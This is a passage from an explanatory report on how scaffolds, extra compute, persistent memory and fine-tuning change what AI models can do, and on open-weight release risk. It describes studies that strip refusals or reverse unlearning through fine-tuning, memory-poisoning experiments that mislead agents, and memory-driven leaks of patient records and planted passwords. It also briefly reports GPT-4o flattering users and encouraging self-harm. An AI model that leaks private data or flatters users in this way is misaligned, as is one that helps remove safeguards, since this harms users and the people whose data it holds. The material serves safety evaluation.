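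These numbers are shaky because Lencevicius counted only one run for each game and scaffold, chose games with a large known gap, and in one case got 58 and 18 from two runs of the same setup. But they fit the explanation that forgetting caused most of the gap. A player discovers the rules of these games by experimenting and can't look them up afterwards. The small OpenAI model resorted to guessing in the same situation. A model needs some record of what it has worked out, which can be a summary, its own notes or its earlier reasoning.

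Newer models still show the gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports ARC Prize's December results, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% with the provider's adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%.

Other scaffolds do more than prevent forgetting. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol in a scaffold where it could write and run code to simulate each game, with 50 lines of instructions on how to approach the task. Sol scored 85.1% on the public games. The same weights had scored 13.3%, 38.3% and 85.1% within a few weeks. Part of the last gain comes from the tools and instructions, so that gain is weaker evidence of what Sol can do unaided.

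When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, the model wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, for example, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solved 25.8% of levels alone and 65.8% in an agent scaffold. Wiping what the scaffold had stored from earlier games made no difference, so the gain came from how the scaffold made the model play.

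These results show how much a ceiling found in testing can depend on the scaffold. They are not a case of a model escaping a capability limit, because nobody had tried to limit Sol or Astra in these experiments. ARC Prize chose a plain scaffold to compare companies fairly, and it thinks a future general AI should be able to cope with one. If a developer had relied on Sol's 13.3% as evidence that the model was bad at learning unfamiliar systems, a customer could have proved the developer wrong by changing two settings. Changing them would have been elicitation, because the settings gave Sol no outside information about the games.

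The size of the gap probably doesn't carry over to most other work. A model can reopen a programmer's files after forgetting them, and the research assistant can reread a paper. The work would be more like ARC-AGI-3 if the assistant had to run a long series of experiments and remember which explanations it had ruled out.

### More compute for each question

Even with a simple scaffold, a user can raise performance by paying for more computing. The UK's AI Security Institute measured this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) by giving models much larger token budgets than testers usually allow. The researchers used one basic ReAct scaffold across seven benchmarks, with summaries of old context and up to 999 chances to submit an answer in the five they ran specially for the study. They describe the results as a lower bound on the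 performance that simple methods can elicit.

Raising a model's token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. The effect on cybersecurity was larger. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by the working time a skilled human would need. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model finished a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

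These budgets are affordable. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so further gains become increasingly expensive. Older models' success rates levelled off at smaller budgets, which suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model as well as the scaffold.

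More computing helps more on some tasks than on others. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. An attacker who breaks into a computer knows at once that the attempt worked, but a user who gets a hundred virology protocols from the research assistant may need a laboratory to find out which of them work, if any.

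Results also depend on how the task is set up. McFadyen and colleagues found that many separate attempts helped most with questions answered in text alone, and least with tasks where the model works in a changing environment. In one version of the experiment, they told the model whether each submission was correct, which made the most difference on software repair and expert questions. Users often can't provide such feedback, so those scores may overstate the performance they would get.

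### Where scaffolds add little

On ordinary coding tasks, switching between good scaffolds often has little effect on the success rate, but it can greatly change the number of tokens used. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) analysed 642 tasks and found that the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task. But one model used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that, with the same model, success rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, while tokens per solved task differed by up to 40-fold.

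Other comparisons find large effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of software problems in a scaffold designed for software and 34% in a general one. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study by Starace that found differences of up to 28 points on GAIA, a test for general assistants. The studies can all be right, because scaffolds that each let a model read files, edit them and run tests will give similar results, while one that lacks something the task requires can do far worse.

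The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) finds that a scaffold's complexity doesn't predict its success. It also reports a wider spread in results for an older model. GPT-4o solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of software problems depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similar pattern on SWE-bench, a software benchmark, when it compared the best models in a basic scaffold with the best agents that outsiders had built. The outsiders' scaffolds gave the largest advantage in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Through that period, even the newest model in a basic scaffold didn't match the previous generation's best agent. The gap then began to close, but AISI cannot tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, scaffold builders had yet to catch up with the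 newest models, or the benchmark had become too easy to show a difference.

*Beyond the Model* (2026) also finds that complex scaffolds generally help less as models improve, though the decline isn't steady. Very weak models may be unable to use a complex scaffold, and strong ones solve many problems without it. The trend may not hold for harder work. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* cites a comparison by Hu and colleagues in which stronger models benefited less on bug-fixing tasks but more on open-ended work in a codebase.

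ARC-AGI-3 partly shows the same absorption. With the plain scaffold, the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 70.3% between versions 6 and 6.2. The gap between the two scaffolds narrowed from 37 points to 30, but some of that narrowing was unavoidable because the adapter score was already close to 100% and had little room to rise.

When a model can do for itself what a scaffold used to add, such as planning and keeping track of its work, a test in a plain scaffold misses less of its ability. But withholding a better scaffold then limits the model less. Better weights still can't replace tools that provide access to something outside the model, such as a current database or a laboratory robot. AISI found that models with web search and biology software could retrieve DNA sequences from online databases, even when the instructions didn't name the sequences. The models still had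 trouble joining the pieces in the right order, a weakness of their own that the tools didn't fix.

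## What does a deployed system gain from memory and continued training?

The summaries and retained reasoning that raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 helped a model get through one game. Persistent memory carries information between sessions, in notes, files or other records that a system keeps outside its weights and rereads later. If a laboratory adds a notebook to the research assistant, the assistant will change with use even though its weights are frozen. After a year it may behave quite differently from the system the company tested.

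### How persistent memory works

A user can tell an assistant to remember something, or the model can save it unprompted during a conversation. A separate process can also read old conversations and pick out what seems useful. The scaffold stores the result as a list of short statements, a folder of files or a searchable database. In a later session, it may paste a summary of everything stored into the prompt, search for entries similar in meaning to the user's question, or let the model open the files itself. In each case the model receives ordinary text, which it can use as Gemini used the Kalamang book.

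It's hard for an agent to know what to remember because, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out, it has to decide before it knows what its next task will be.

Saved facts differ from saved procedures, which developers often call skills. A fact might be that the laboratory's incubator runs one degree too warm. A skill is a set of ordered steps, usually with a note on when to use them and sometimes working code. The model only has to look up a fact and apply it, but with a skill it has to recognise that the procedure fits the task, open it and carry out the steps.

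The main consumer assistants all have some form of memory. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of facts, which the model added to mainly when a user asked it to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that reviews past chats and selects what to keep. The 2026 version also revises old entries, so that a trip planned for July becomes a past trip once July is over. In OpenAI's own tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

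*Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude has shared one memory between its chat and its task-running product, Cowork, since August 2026. In November, Google began rolling out a page where Gemini users can see, edit and delete what the assistant remembers (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*). OpenAI tells ChatGPT users who want to delete something completely to remove it from the memory summary, the saved memories, the chats, any uploaded files and any connected apps, because deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it.

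Agents that work for the same business can pool their experience, as Drexler described, without any training. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a service in which memories are files that the model reads and writes with its usual command-line tools. Several agents can use the same store, and a log records which agent and session each memory came from. Anthropic later added its own form of dreaming, a scheduled process that reviews many sessions, looks for mistakes that recur across agents and rewrites the memory. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says that developers can approve these changes or let them take effect automatically.

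Some customers report very large gains. Rakuten says its agents make 97% fewer errors on the first pass, and the legal AI company Harvey says completion rates rose about sixfold in its tests. Anthropic published these figures to promote the product and did not describe the tests. Harvey's agents remembered things like workarounds for particular file types, and a few of these could raise the completion rate a lot if the same problem had been stopping many jobs.

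### PAST-Bench: the same agent with and without its memories

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measures how much memory itself contributes by running agents with their saved memories switched on and off. It has 26 scenarios containing 204 tasks, or episodes, in total. The agent starts each episode in a fresh session, with nothing left in its context from earlier ones, so it can carry over only what it saved. For example, it might learn a rule in an early episode and have to apply it without a reminder in a later one.

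Each test episode has two matched runs with the same model, prompt, tools, grader and random seed. The agent can use what earlier episodes left behind in one run but not in the other. The gain for a scenario is the difference between the average scores, which run from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta = S_{\text{memory on}} - S_{\text{memory off}}$$

The scenarios cover four kinds of task:

- **Memory** (5 scenarios, 41 episodes): the agent has to recall and apply a simple fact, preference or rule.
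- **Procedural reuse** (8 scenarios, 64 episodes): the agent has to repeat a technical workflow, and it loses credit for skipping steps or doing them in the wrong order.
- **Information gathering** (6 scenarios, 48 episodes): the researchers put the answer in the agent's store beforehand, and the agent has to think of looking there.
- **Update** (7 scenarios, 51 episodes): a correction replaces an older entry, and the agent has to use the new one without falling back on the old.

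Xue and colleagues also included control episodes with irrelevant, outdated or misleading entries, to catch agents that succeeded by a shortcut. The table shows results for seven models in a scaffold called Hermes, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Score, memory off | Score, memory on | Gain: memory | Gain: procedures | Gain: information gathering | Gain: update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
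| GLM-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.71 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +0.11 | +0.36 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.57 | 0.73 | +0.33 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.50 | 0.67 | +0.33 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.18 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.53 | 0.66 | +0.26 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.75 | +0.37 | +0.19 | +0.07 | +0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.71 | +0.32 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.67 | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.28 |

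GLM-5.1's overall score, for example, rose from 0.52 to 0.71. Its score rose from 0.53 to 0.90 on update tasks and from 0.51 to 0.74 on memory tasks, but only from 0.44 to 0.53 on procedure tasks. The overall score weights the four kinds of task equally, so update and memory tasks accounted for about three-quarters of the gain.

The other models show a similar pattern. Across all seven, the average gain was 0.30 on memory tasks and 0.26 on update tasks, compared with 0.10 on procedures and 0.08 on information gathering. The difference matters for capability limits because memory and update tasks depend on details the model could not have known without its notes, so notes that work at all should raise the score. Repeating a workflow is closer to what people mean by getting better at a job, and the gain on procedures was only a third of the gain on memory tasks.

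The agents' logs suggest two reasons for this. Agents often completed a workflow successfully but left the steps in the transcript or scattered them over several near-duplicate notes, so they had no single procedure to open later. In the information-gathering tasks, they tended to answer or act before checking their memory store.

Xue and colleagues tried to fix such problems with an improved scaffold, Hermes+. With MiniMax-M2.7, Hermes+ raised the overall gain from 0.13 to 0.15, an increase smaller than the variation between runs, and lowered the gain on procedures from 0.05 to −0.02. One of its changes, saving workflows as ranked skills, doubled the gain on procedures to 0.10 when they tested it alone. But the agent's score on those tasks with memory on fell from 0.55 to 0.47, and the gain grew only because the score with memory off fell further.

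The choice of scaffold made a large difference. With MiniMax-M2.7 in the Agent-Zero scaffold, turning memory on lowered the overall score by 0.08. A developer who finds that memory adds little in its own scaffold can't assume it will add little in a customer's. The benchmark is also artificial, with scenarios of about eight episodes that never interact, whereas an office assistant may build up months of notes on overlapping subjects.

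### Learning from earlier work

Memory can help more when an agent does many similar jobs in a row and keeps only the lessons that prove reliable. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records what worked and what to avoid after each task. A language model then rates each lesson, using only evidence the agent could see, such as error messages. The system later uses these ratings to decide which memories to retrieve, merge or retire.

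The memory starts empty and grows as the agent works through a benchmark. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with those for Synapse, an older method in which the agent sees records of its earlier attempts.

| Benchmark | No memory | Synapse | MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 68.4% | 69.2% | 75.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 78.2% | 77.8% | 85.3% |
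| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 56.4% | 57.5% | 69.1% |
| Mind2Web (steps on websites) | 46.4% | 47.1% | 55.5% |

Synapse made almost no difference, while MemGuard added between 7 and 13 points. The agent also needed fewer steps, for example 5.9 per task on WebArena instead of 8.1. The gains were largest on websites, perhaps because an agent that has learned where to find a setting on a site can reuse that knowledge.

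Wang and colleagues note that their system cannot make up for reasoning or tool-use abilities that the underlying agent lacks. The research assistant would therefore not work out the missing virology just by keeping notes. But if a user pasted in papers on the subject, the assistant could save notes on them for the next day, along with a record of which suggestions had worked in the lab. Notes that persist between jobs also defeat Drexler's precaution of restarting the system each time.

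### Why one test at release is not enough

A growing memory can also change how safely a system behaves, even if nobody tries to misuse it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant in a medical practice that has stored notes on one diabetic patient's treatment. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant retrieves the first patient's records and includes them in its reply.

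Counting such failures over time doesn't show whether memory caused them, because the work may change too. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company, in the period before its collapse. Violations rose both with memory on and with memory off, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

The researchers therefore kept the test questions fixed and changed only the memory. They fed an office assistant the first 200 interactions from a long series, saved a snapshot of its memory, and asked it 40 test questions, or probes, without letting it store anything from them. They repeated this with the first 400 interactions, then 600, and so on, always with the same probes. For every answer they also generated one with no memory at all. A violation counted as memory-induced only if the answer with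 memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content came from something the assistant had retrieved. If *U* is 1 for such a violation and 0 otherwise, the rate after ℓ interactions over a set *T* of probes *x* is:

$$q(\ell) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{x \in T} U(x, \ell)$$

In most of the eight memory designs tested, this rate rose as the memory grew. Designs that searched the whole history reached about 0.3 to 0.5 in two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office. A design that kept only recent exchanges stayed around 0.1 to 0.2. Shuffling the interactions did not remove the trend, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

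Summaries also caused problems. One assistant processed two emails, one offering an employee £15,000 in severance and the other offering a different employee £25,000, and summarized them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

The main set of probes used harmless requests that at least one design had already failed on in a pilot, so these rates do not show how often real assistants fail. On a random sample of harmless requests, the rates were lower but still rose.

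Al-Tawaha and colleagues found the same trend in OpenClaw and SecLaw, agents that work on a user's own computer and keep their memory in plain text files. The researchers planted fake passwords and checked whether the agent exposed them while following one of its own saved workflows. They padded the memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated developer work. Exposure increased in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the problem. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 0.10 on OpenClaw and 0.30 on SecLaw, though these figures are imprecise because there were only 20 probes.

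A test at release is usually run at ℓ = 0, when the memory is empty, so the office assistants' rate of memory-induced violations is zero by definition. The test doesn't show how steeply that rate will rise, which depends on the memory design and on what each customer's copy has stored. Two laboratories could start with identical research assistants and have systems with different failure rates a few months later.

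Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured unsafe behaviour rather than skill. The office assistants could always have repeated one patient's details to another patient, and accumulated memory only made this more likely, so the results are not evidence that capability limits weaken over time. But an agent's score on capability tests also depends on what it has stored, as *PAST-Bench* and *MemGuard* show. Testers could apply the study's method to capabilities by running a fixed set of tests with memories of increasing size.

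A larger memory does not always make an agent easier to mislead. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted misleading entries in agents' memories and tested them over three rounds of related tasks. On workflow tasks, the bad memories misled DeepSeek-V3.2 in 75.9% of cases in the first round and 84.3% in the third. When a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution, the figure rose from 73.5% to 94.0%. But on question-answering tasks without that feedback, several models hardly changed and one improved slightly. User feedback may therefore matter as much as how much an agent remembers.

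In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that developers should report safety measurements taken over long periods of realistic use and be ready to suspend memory updates when something goes wrong. Software can also check what an agent retrieves before the agent answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that caught at least 97% of memory-induced violations in their two invented workplaces, but it also raised many false alarms.

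### Learning in the weights

None of this changes the model's weights. In continual learning, a deployed system would also update its weights as it works. It would collect examples from use, such as a user's correction or a program that passed its tests, fine-tune briefly on them, and continue with the updated weights. What it learned would then take up no space in the prompt, and the system would not need to retrieve the right note at the right moment.

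The main technical obstacle to continued training is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The network uses the same weights for many skills. Training on new examples changes those weights to reduce error on those examples, which can damage old skills that the examples don't cover. Developers can mix in old examples, penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier skills, or put the new learning in a small separate set of weights. These remedies require extra computing or leave the model less room to learn.

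*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a research system that writes its own training material. Given a passage, the model writes out its implications and fine-tunes itself on them. An outer round of training rewards the model for writing material that helps it answer questions about the passage from memory. Its accuracy on these questions reached 47.0%, compared with 33.5% when the researchers fine-tuned it on the passage alone. But when they applied many updates in a row, the model gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages.

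Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), thinks forgetting is "totally curable". According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two researchers have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton bases his optimism on the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a small share of a network's least-used units. Published experiments on the algorithm mostly addressed a related problem, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new, and used networks far smaller than today's language models. It is not yet clear that this approach would stop a large model from forgetting.

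The memory features of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't work this way. They keep information in a form that users can read and delete, which would be much harder if it were spread through the weights. Companies sometimes call this continuous learning anyway, as one business customer does in Anthropic's announcement. Cursor, a widely used code editor, has come closer to actual continuous learning. In 2025 it described retraining its code-suggestion model on whether users accepted the suggestions, and releasing new versions several times a day. It trains the model centrally, so each new version goes to everyone instead of each copy learning from its own user.

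What an AI system learns by changing its weights would be harder to supervise than what it stores in notes. A laboratory can read its research assistant's notes, delete a page on virology, or erase all of them and get back the system it bought. If the assistant had learned the same material by changing its weights, nobody could find it by reading them. Restoring an older copy of the weights would remove the material, but also everything useful the assistant had learned since.

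## Can fine-tuning restore what a developer removed?

A model that keeps learning changes its weights through use, but someone can also change them deliberately by fine-tuning the research assistant on the field its developer removed. How hard it is to restore that knowledge depends on how the developer removed it. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. Refusal training and unlearning come later and make comparatively small adjustments to a model that had already learned the subject, so a small amount of further training can often reverse them.

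### Refusals

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, and its effect on behaviour may be shallow. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a release policy statement from the AI company Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models, cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. The company concludes that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open-weight model.

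In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well refusals last by modifying 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. They modified each model in nine ways, some meant to cause harm and some imitating ordinary customization, then scored it from 0 to 1 on how fully, specifically and convincingly it answered harmful requests. A modification counted only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%, because heavy retraining can produce a model that complies with every request but retains little knowledge. Without that condition, one model's knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%.

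Even with the condition, the worst score for each of the 21 models was above 0.74. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

Five of the 21 were versions of a Llama model that researchers had trained to resist modification. Most of these defenses made little difference. One called TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test before anyone modified it, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Defenses worked better against weaker modifications. When Hossain and colleagues deliberately weakened the modification, a well-tuned defense cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, so a defense like that might stop someone who gives up quickly.

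### Unlearning: hidden or erased?

Unlearning targets the knowledge itself, so it is a capability limit if it works. One common method trains the model to do badly on text about the unwanted subject while still doing well on other text. Another, called RMU, disrupts the model's internal processing when the subject comes up. Afterwards the model fails questions it used to answer correctly, but it would also fail them if the training had left the knowledge in the weights and only made it hard to reach.

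Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test to tell these cases apart. They start from a definition of erasure. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If *Y* is the answer, θ is the trained weights and *U* is the unlearning procedure, then *U* has erased the fact when

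$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Here *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The equation means that, after unlearning, the weights contain no information about which year was right.

Researchers can't easily calculate this for a large model, so the test estimates it:

1. Collect facts that are independent of each other, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
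2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Ask it about the remaining fifth.

The retraining never mentions the facts in the last step. If the model now gets them right, they must have been in the weights all along. Deeb and Roger express the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

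Researchers tried to remove facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, such as the years of major events and answers to questions about hazardous subjects, using three unlearning methods. Each time, they retrained the model on 628 of these facts and tested it on 157 others. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Retraining often brought the removed facts back even when stronger unlearning had badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

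This is worse for a developer than finding that someone can reteach a removed subject. Suppose the company had used one of these methods to remove the research assistant's knowledge of virology and then published the weights. Someone who had only part of the removed material might be able to recover much of the rest.

The results were different for facts that a model had learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model invented birthdays and then applied unlearning, and for two of the three methods the recovery rate was below 35%. The questions had four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. These two methods had therefore apparently erased most of what they targeted. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, researchers who test unlearning on invented facts may overestimate how well it would work on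 knowledge from pretraining.

A low recovery rate in this test doesn't prove that the facts were erased. The model could still hold each one in a different part of its weights, so retraining on some might not bring back the others. The test also requires facts that are independent of each other, so it can't show whether a developer has removed a skill such as programming, where learning one part helps with the others.

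Research from 2026 mostly supports the 2024 result. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) examined models' internal representations and found that unlearning may act more like suppression than removal. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reaches a similar view of most methods that adjust weights against the unwanted text, and calls true forgetting an open challenge. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a harmless use of the same weakness, a simulated pupil made by suppressing part of a model's knowledge. The pupil regains much of that knowledge when another model coaches it. This recovery is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than Deeb and Roger's test, because coaching may also reteach the material from scratch.

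*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) introduces a method, DareU, that is a partial exception. When fine-tuned on the removed material, a model treated with DareU relearned it more slowly than models treated with several older methods, but faster than a model never trained on it. The experiment used TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts, so Deeb and Roger's warning applies here.

Erasing a fact may not be enough if the model can work it out from other things it knows. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) addresses this by identifying the related facts that would let a model reconstruct the erased one, and removing a selection of them too. The model forgot much more deeply and lost little of its usefulness. For a field like virology, though, the related facts include a good deal of ordinary biology, which the research assistant needs.

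Even completely erasing the material wouldn't determine how quickly a model can learn it again. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that two models can contain equally little information about a subject and still respond differently to training on it. Deeb and Roger's equation describes what is in the weights now, while tamper resistance depends on how they change under further training. How quickly a model can learn the material is also a question for models that never saw it in pretraining.

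### Hundreds of steps, or an accident

Researchers often measure tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights once using a small batch of examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that dozens of steps have consistently undone the best safety fine-tuning and unlearning methods. Papers that introduce special defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers tested those defenses, the best held for only several hundred steps. The more resistant defenses also tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

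Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defense can only increase the work required. Several hundred steps is not much work, since they estimate that even thousands may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, but nobody yet knows how much bigger.

A customer can also weaken a safeguard by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that an undefended Llama model averaged 0.35 on harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data, and 0.85 after fine-tuning meant to cause harm. These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the training settings that raised each score most.

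Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tested something closer to what an ordinary customer would do. They fine-tuned four small models on harmless material such as school mathematics, science questions and reading comprehension. They measured how well each model learned its task and how it answered 1,840 unsafe questions. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the training data, then less common. By the last pass, when the models were usually best at their tasks, only the smallest had become more harmful on average. The two largest were about as harmful as when they started, and the other had become safer.

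Some of the apparent harm was also measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions answered everything with a single letter, and the automatic judge often labelled these meaningless replies unsafe. Accidental weakening does happen, but its measured rate depends on the model, the task and the judge.

Fine-tuning can also restore unlearned knowledge by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless text brought back content that three unlearning methods had suppressed. The method that suppressed it soonest was also especially easy to reverse. A laboratory that fine-tuned the research assistant on its own reports might therefore restore some of the removed virology knowledge without knowing it, and would probably not test for that.

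### Judging a release by its fine-tuned ceiling

If outsiders can remove a model's refusals, tests of how often it refuses are a poor measure of the risk of publishing its weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made this criticism of earlier releases in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, they fine-tuned it to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested the result.

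A developer can't control open weights after release, so it should assume that somebody competent will retrain them. If that person publishes the result, everyone else only has to download it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The developer should therefore judge the release by the most capable version that a realistic adversary could produce. If that version is not dangerous, the release is safe even if every safeguard fails.

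OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that the company asked about this ceiling. The first was whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what people could already do in biology with open models. If they could already download an equally capable model, gpt-oss would add little.

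Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained the model using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. Training it not to refuse unsafe requests brought its refusal rate on them close to 0%, and it kept its other abilities. For biology, they added specialist data and practice with a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on hacking puzzles from public competitions.

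| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of fine-tuning | Large gains on many tests | Slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Compared with OpenAI's o3 | Below it on all but one internal test; about level on external tests | Below it or level |
| Compared with human experts | Above them on some written questions; below them at finding errors in laboratory protocols | No human test, but the researchers expected professionals to do far better |
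| Compared with other open models | Usually the most capable, by a small margin | Not compared |

OpenAI had already judged o3, a closed model, to be below the High level in both fields. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below that level too.

Fine-tuning helped more in biology than in cybersecurity because the model had different weaknesses in each. In biology, much of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned one beat the experts. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss had never refused the test tasks, and the browser rarely helped. Most failures came from weak general skills as an agent. For example, the model managed its time badly or abandoned a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in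 those skills, and a little more training on hacking puzzles did not improve them much. In the simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints.

Wallace and colleagues say that their estimate of the ceiling may be too low. Their training data was limited, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. People who downloaded the weights in 2025 can also use them with better scaffolds built later. But Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

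Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of comparing each release with earlier ones. If every new model is only slightly more capable than the last open one, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. The fixed threshold therefore matters as well.

Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. Thinking Machines describes a similar study of Inkling, which it released in July 2026, and the smaller Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons-related science and cybersecurity. The modified models gave no new help with these tasks and performed about as well as existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, and Thinking Machines concluded that publishing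 the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

This is weaker evidence of a ceiling than OpenAI's study. Thinking Machines published no scores and described training the models only to comply, without the extra training in dangerous subjects that OpenAI gave gpt-oss. In both cases, the developer could release the weights because the model was not capable enough to reach the threshold. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach it, and say developers will then probably need new approaches.

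### Open weights and hosted fine-tuning

Without publishing the weights, a developer can also let customers fine-tune its model as a paid service. On Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, customers choose the data and much of the training procedure.

| | Open weights | Hosted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see how people use the model | Nobody centrally | The provider |
| Defenses during and after fine-tuning | Only if the user applies them | The provider can require them |
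| Response to misuse | Existing copies stay in use | The provider can revoke access |
| Hardware | The user buys or rents it | The provider supplies it |

Casper and colleagues give an example of why it helps to be able to withdraw a model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done this with its open-weight gpt-oss models, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

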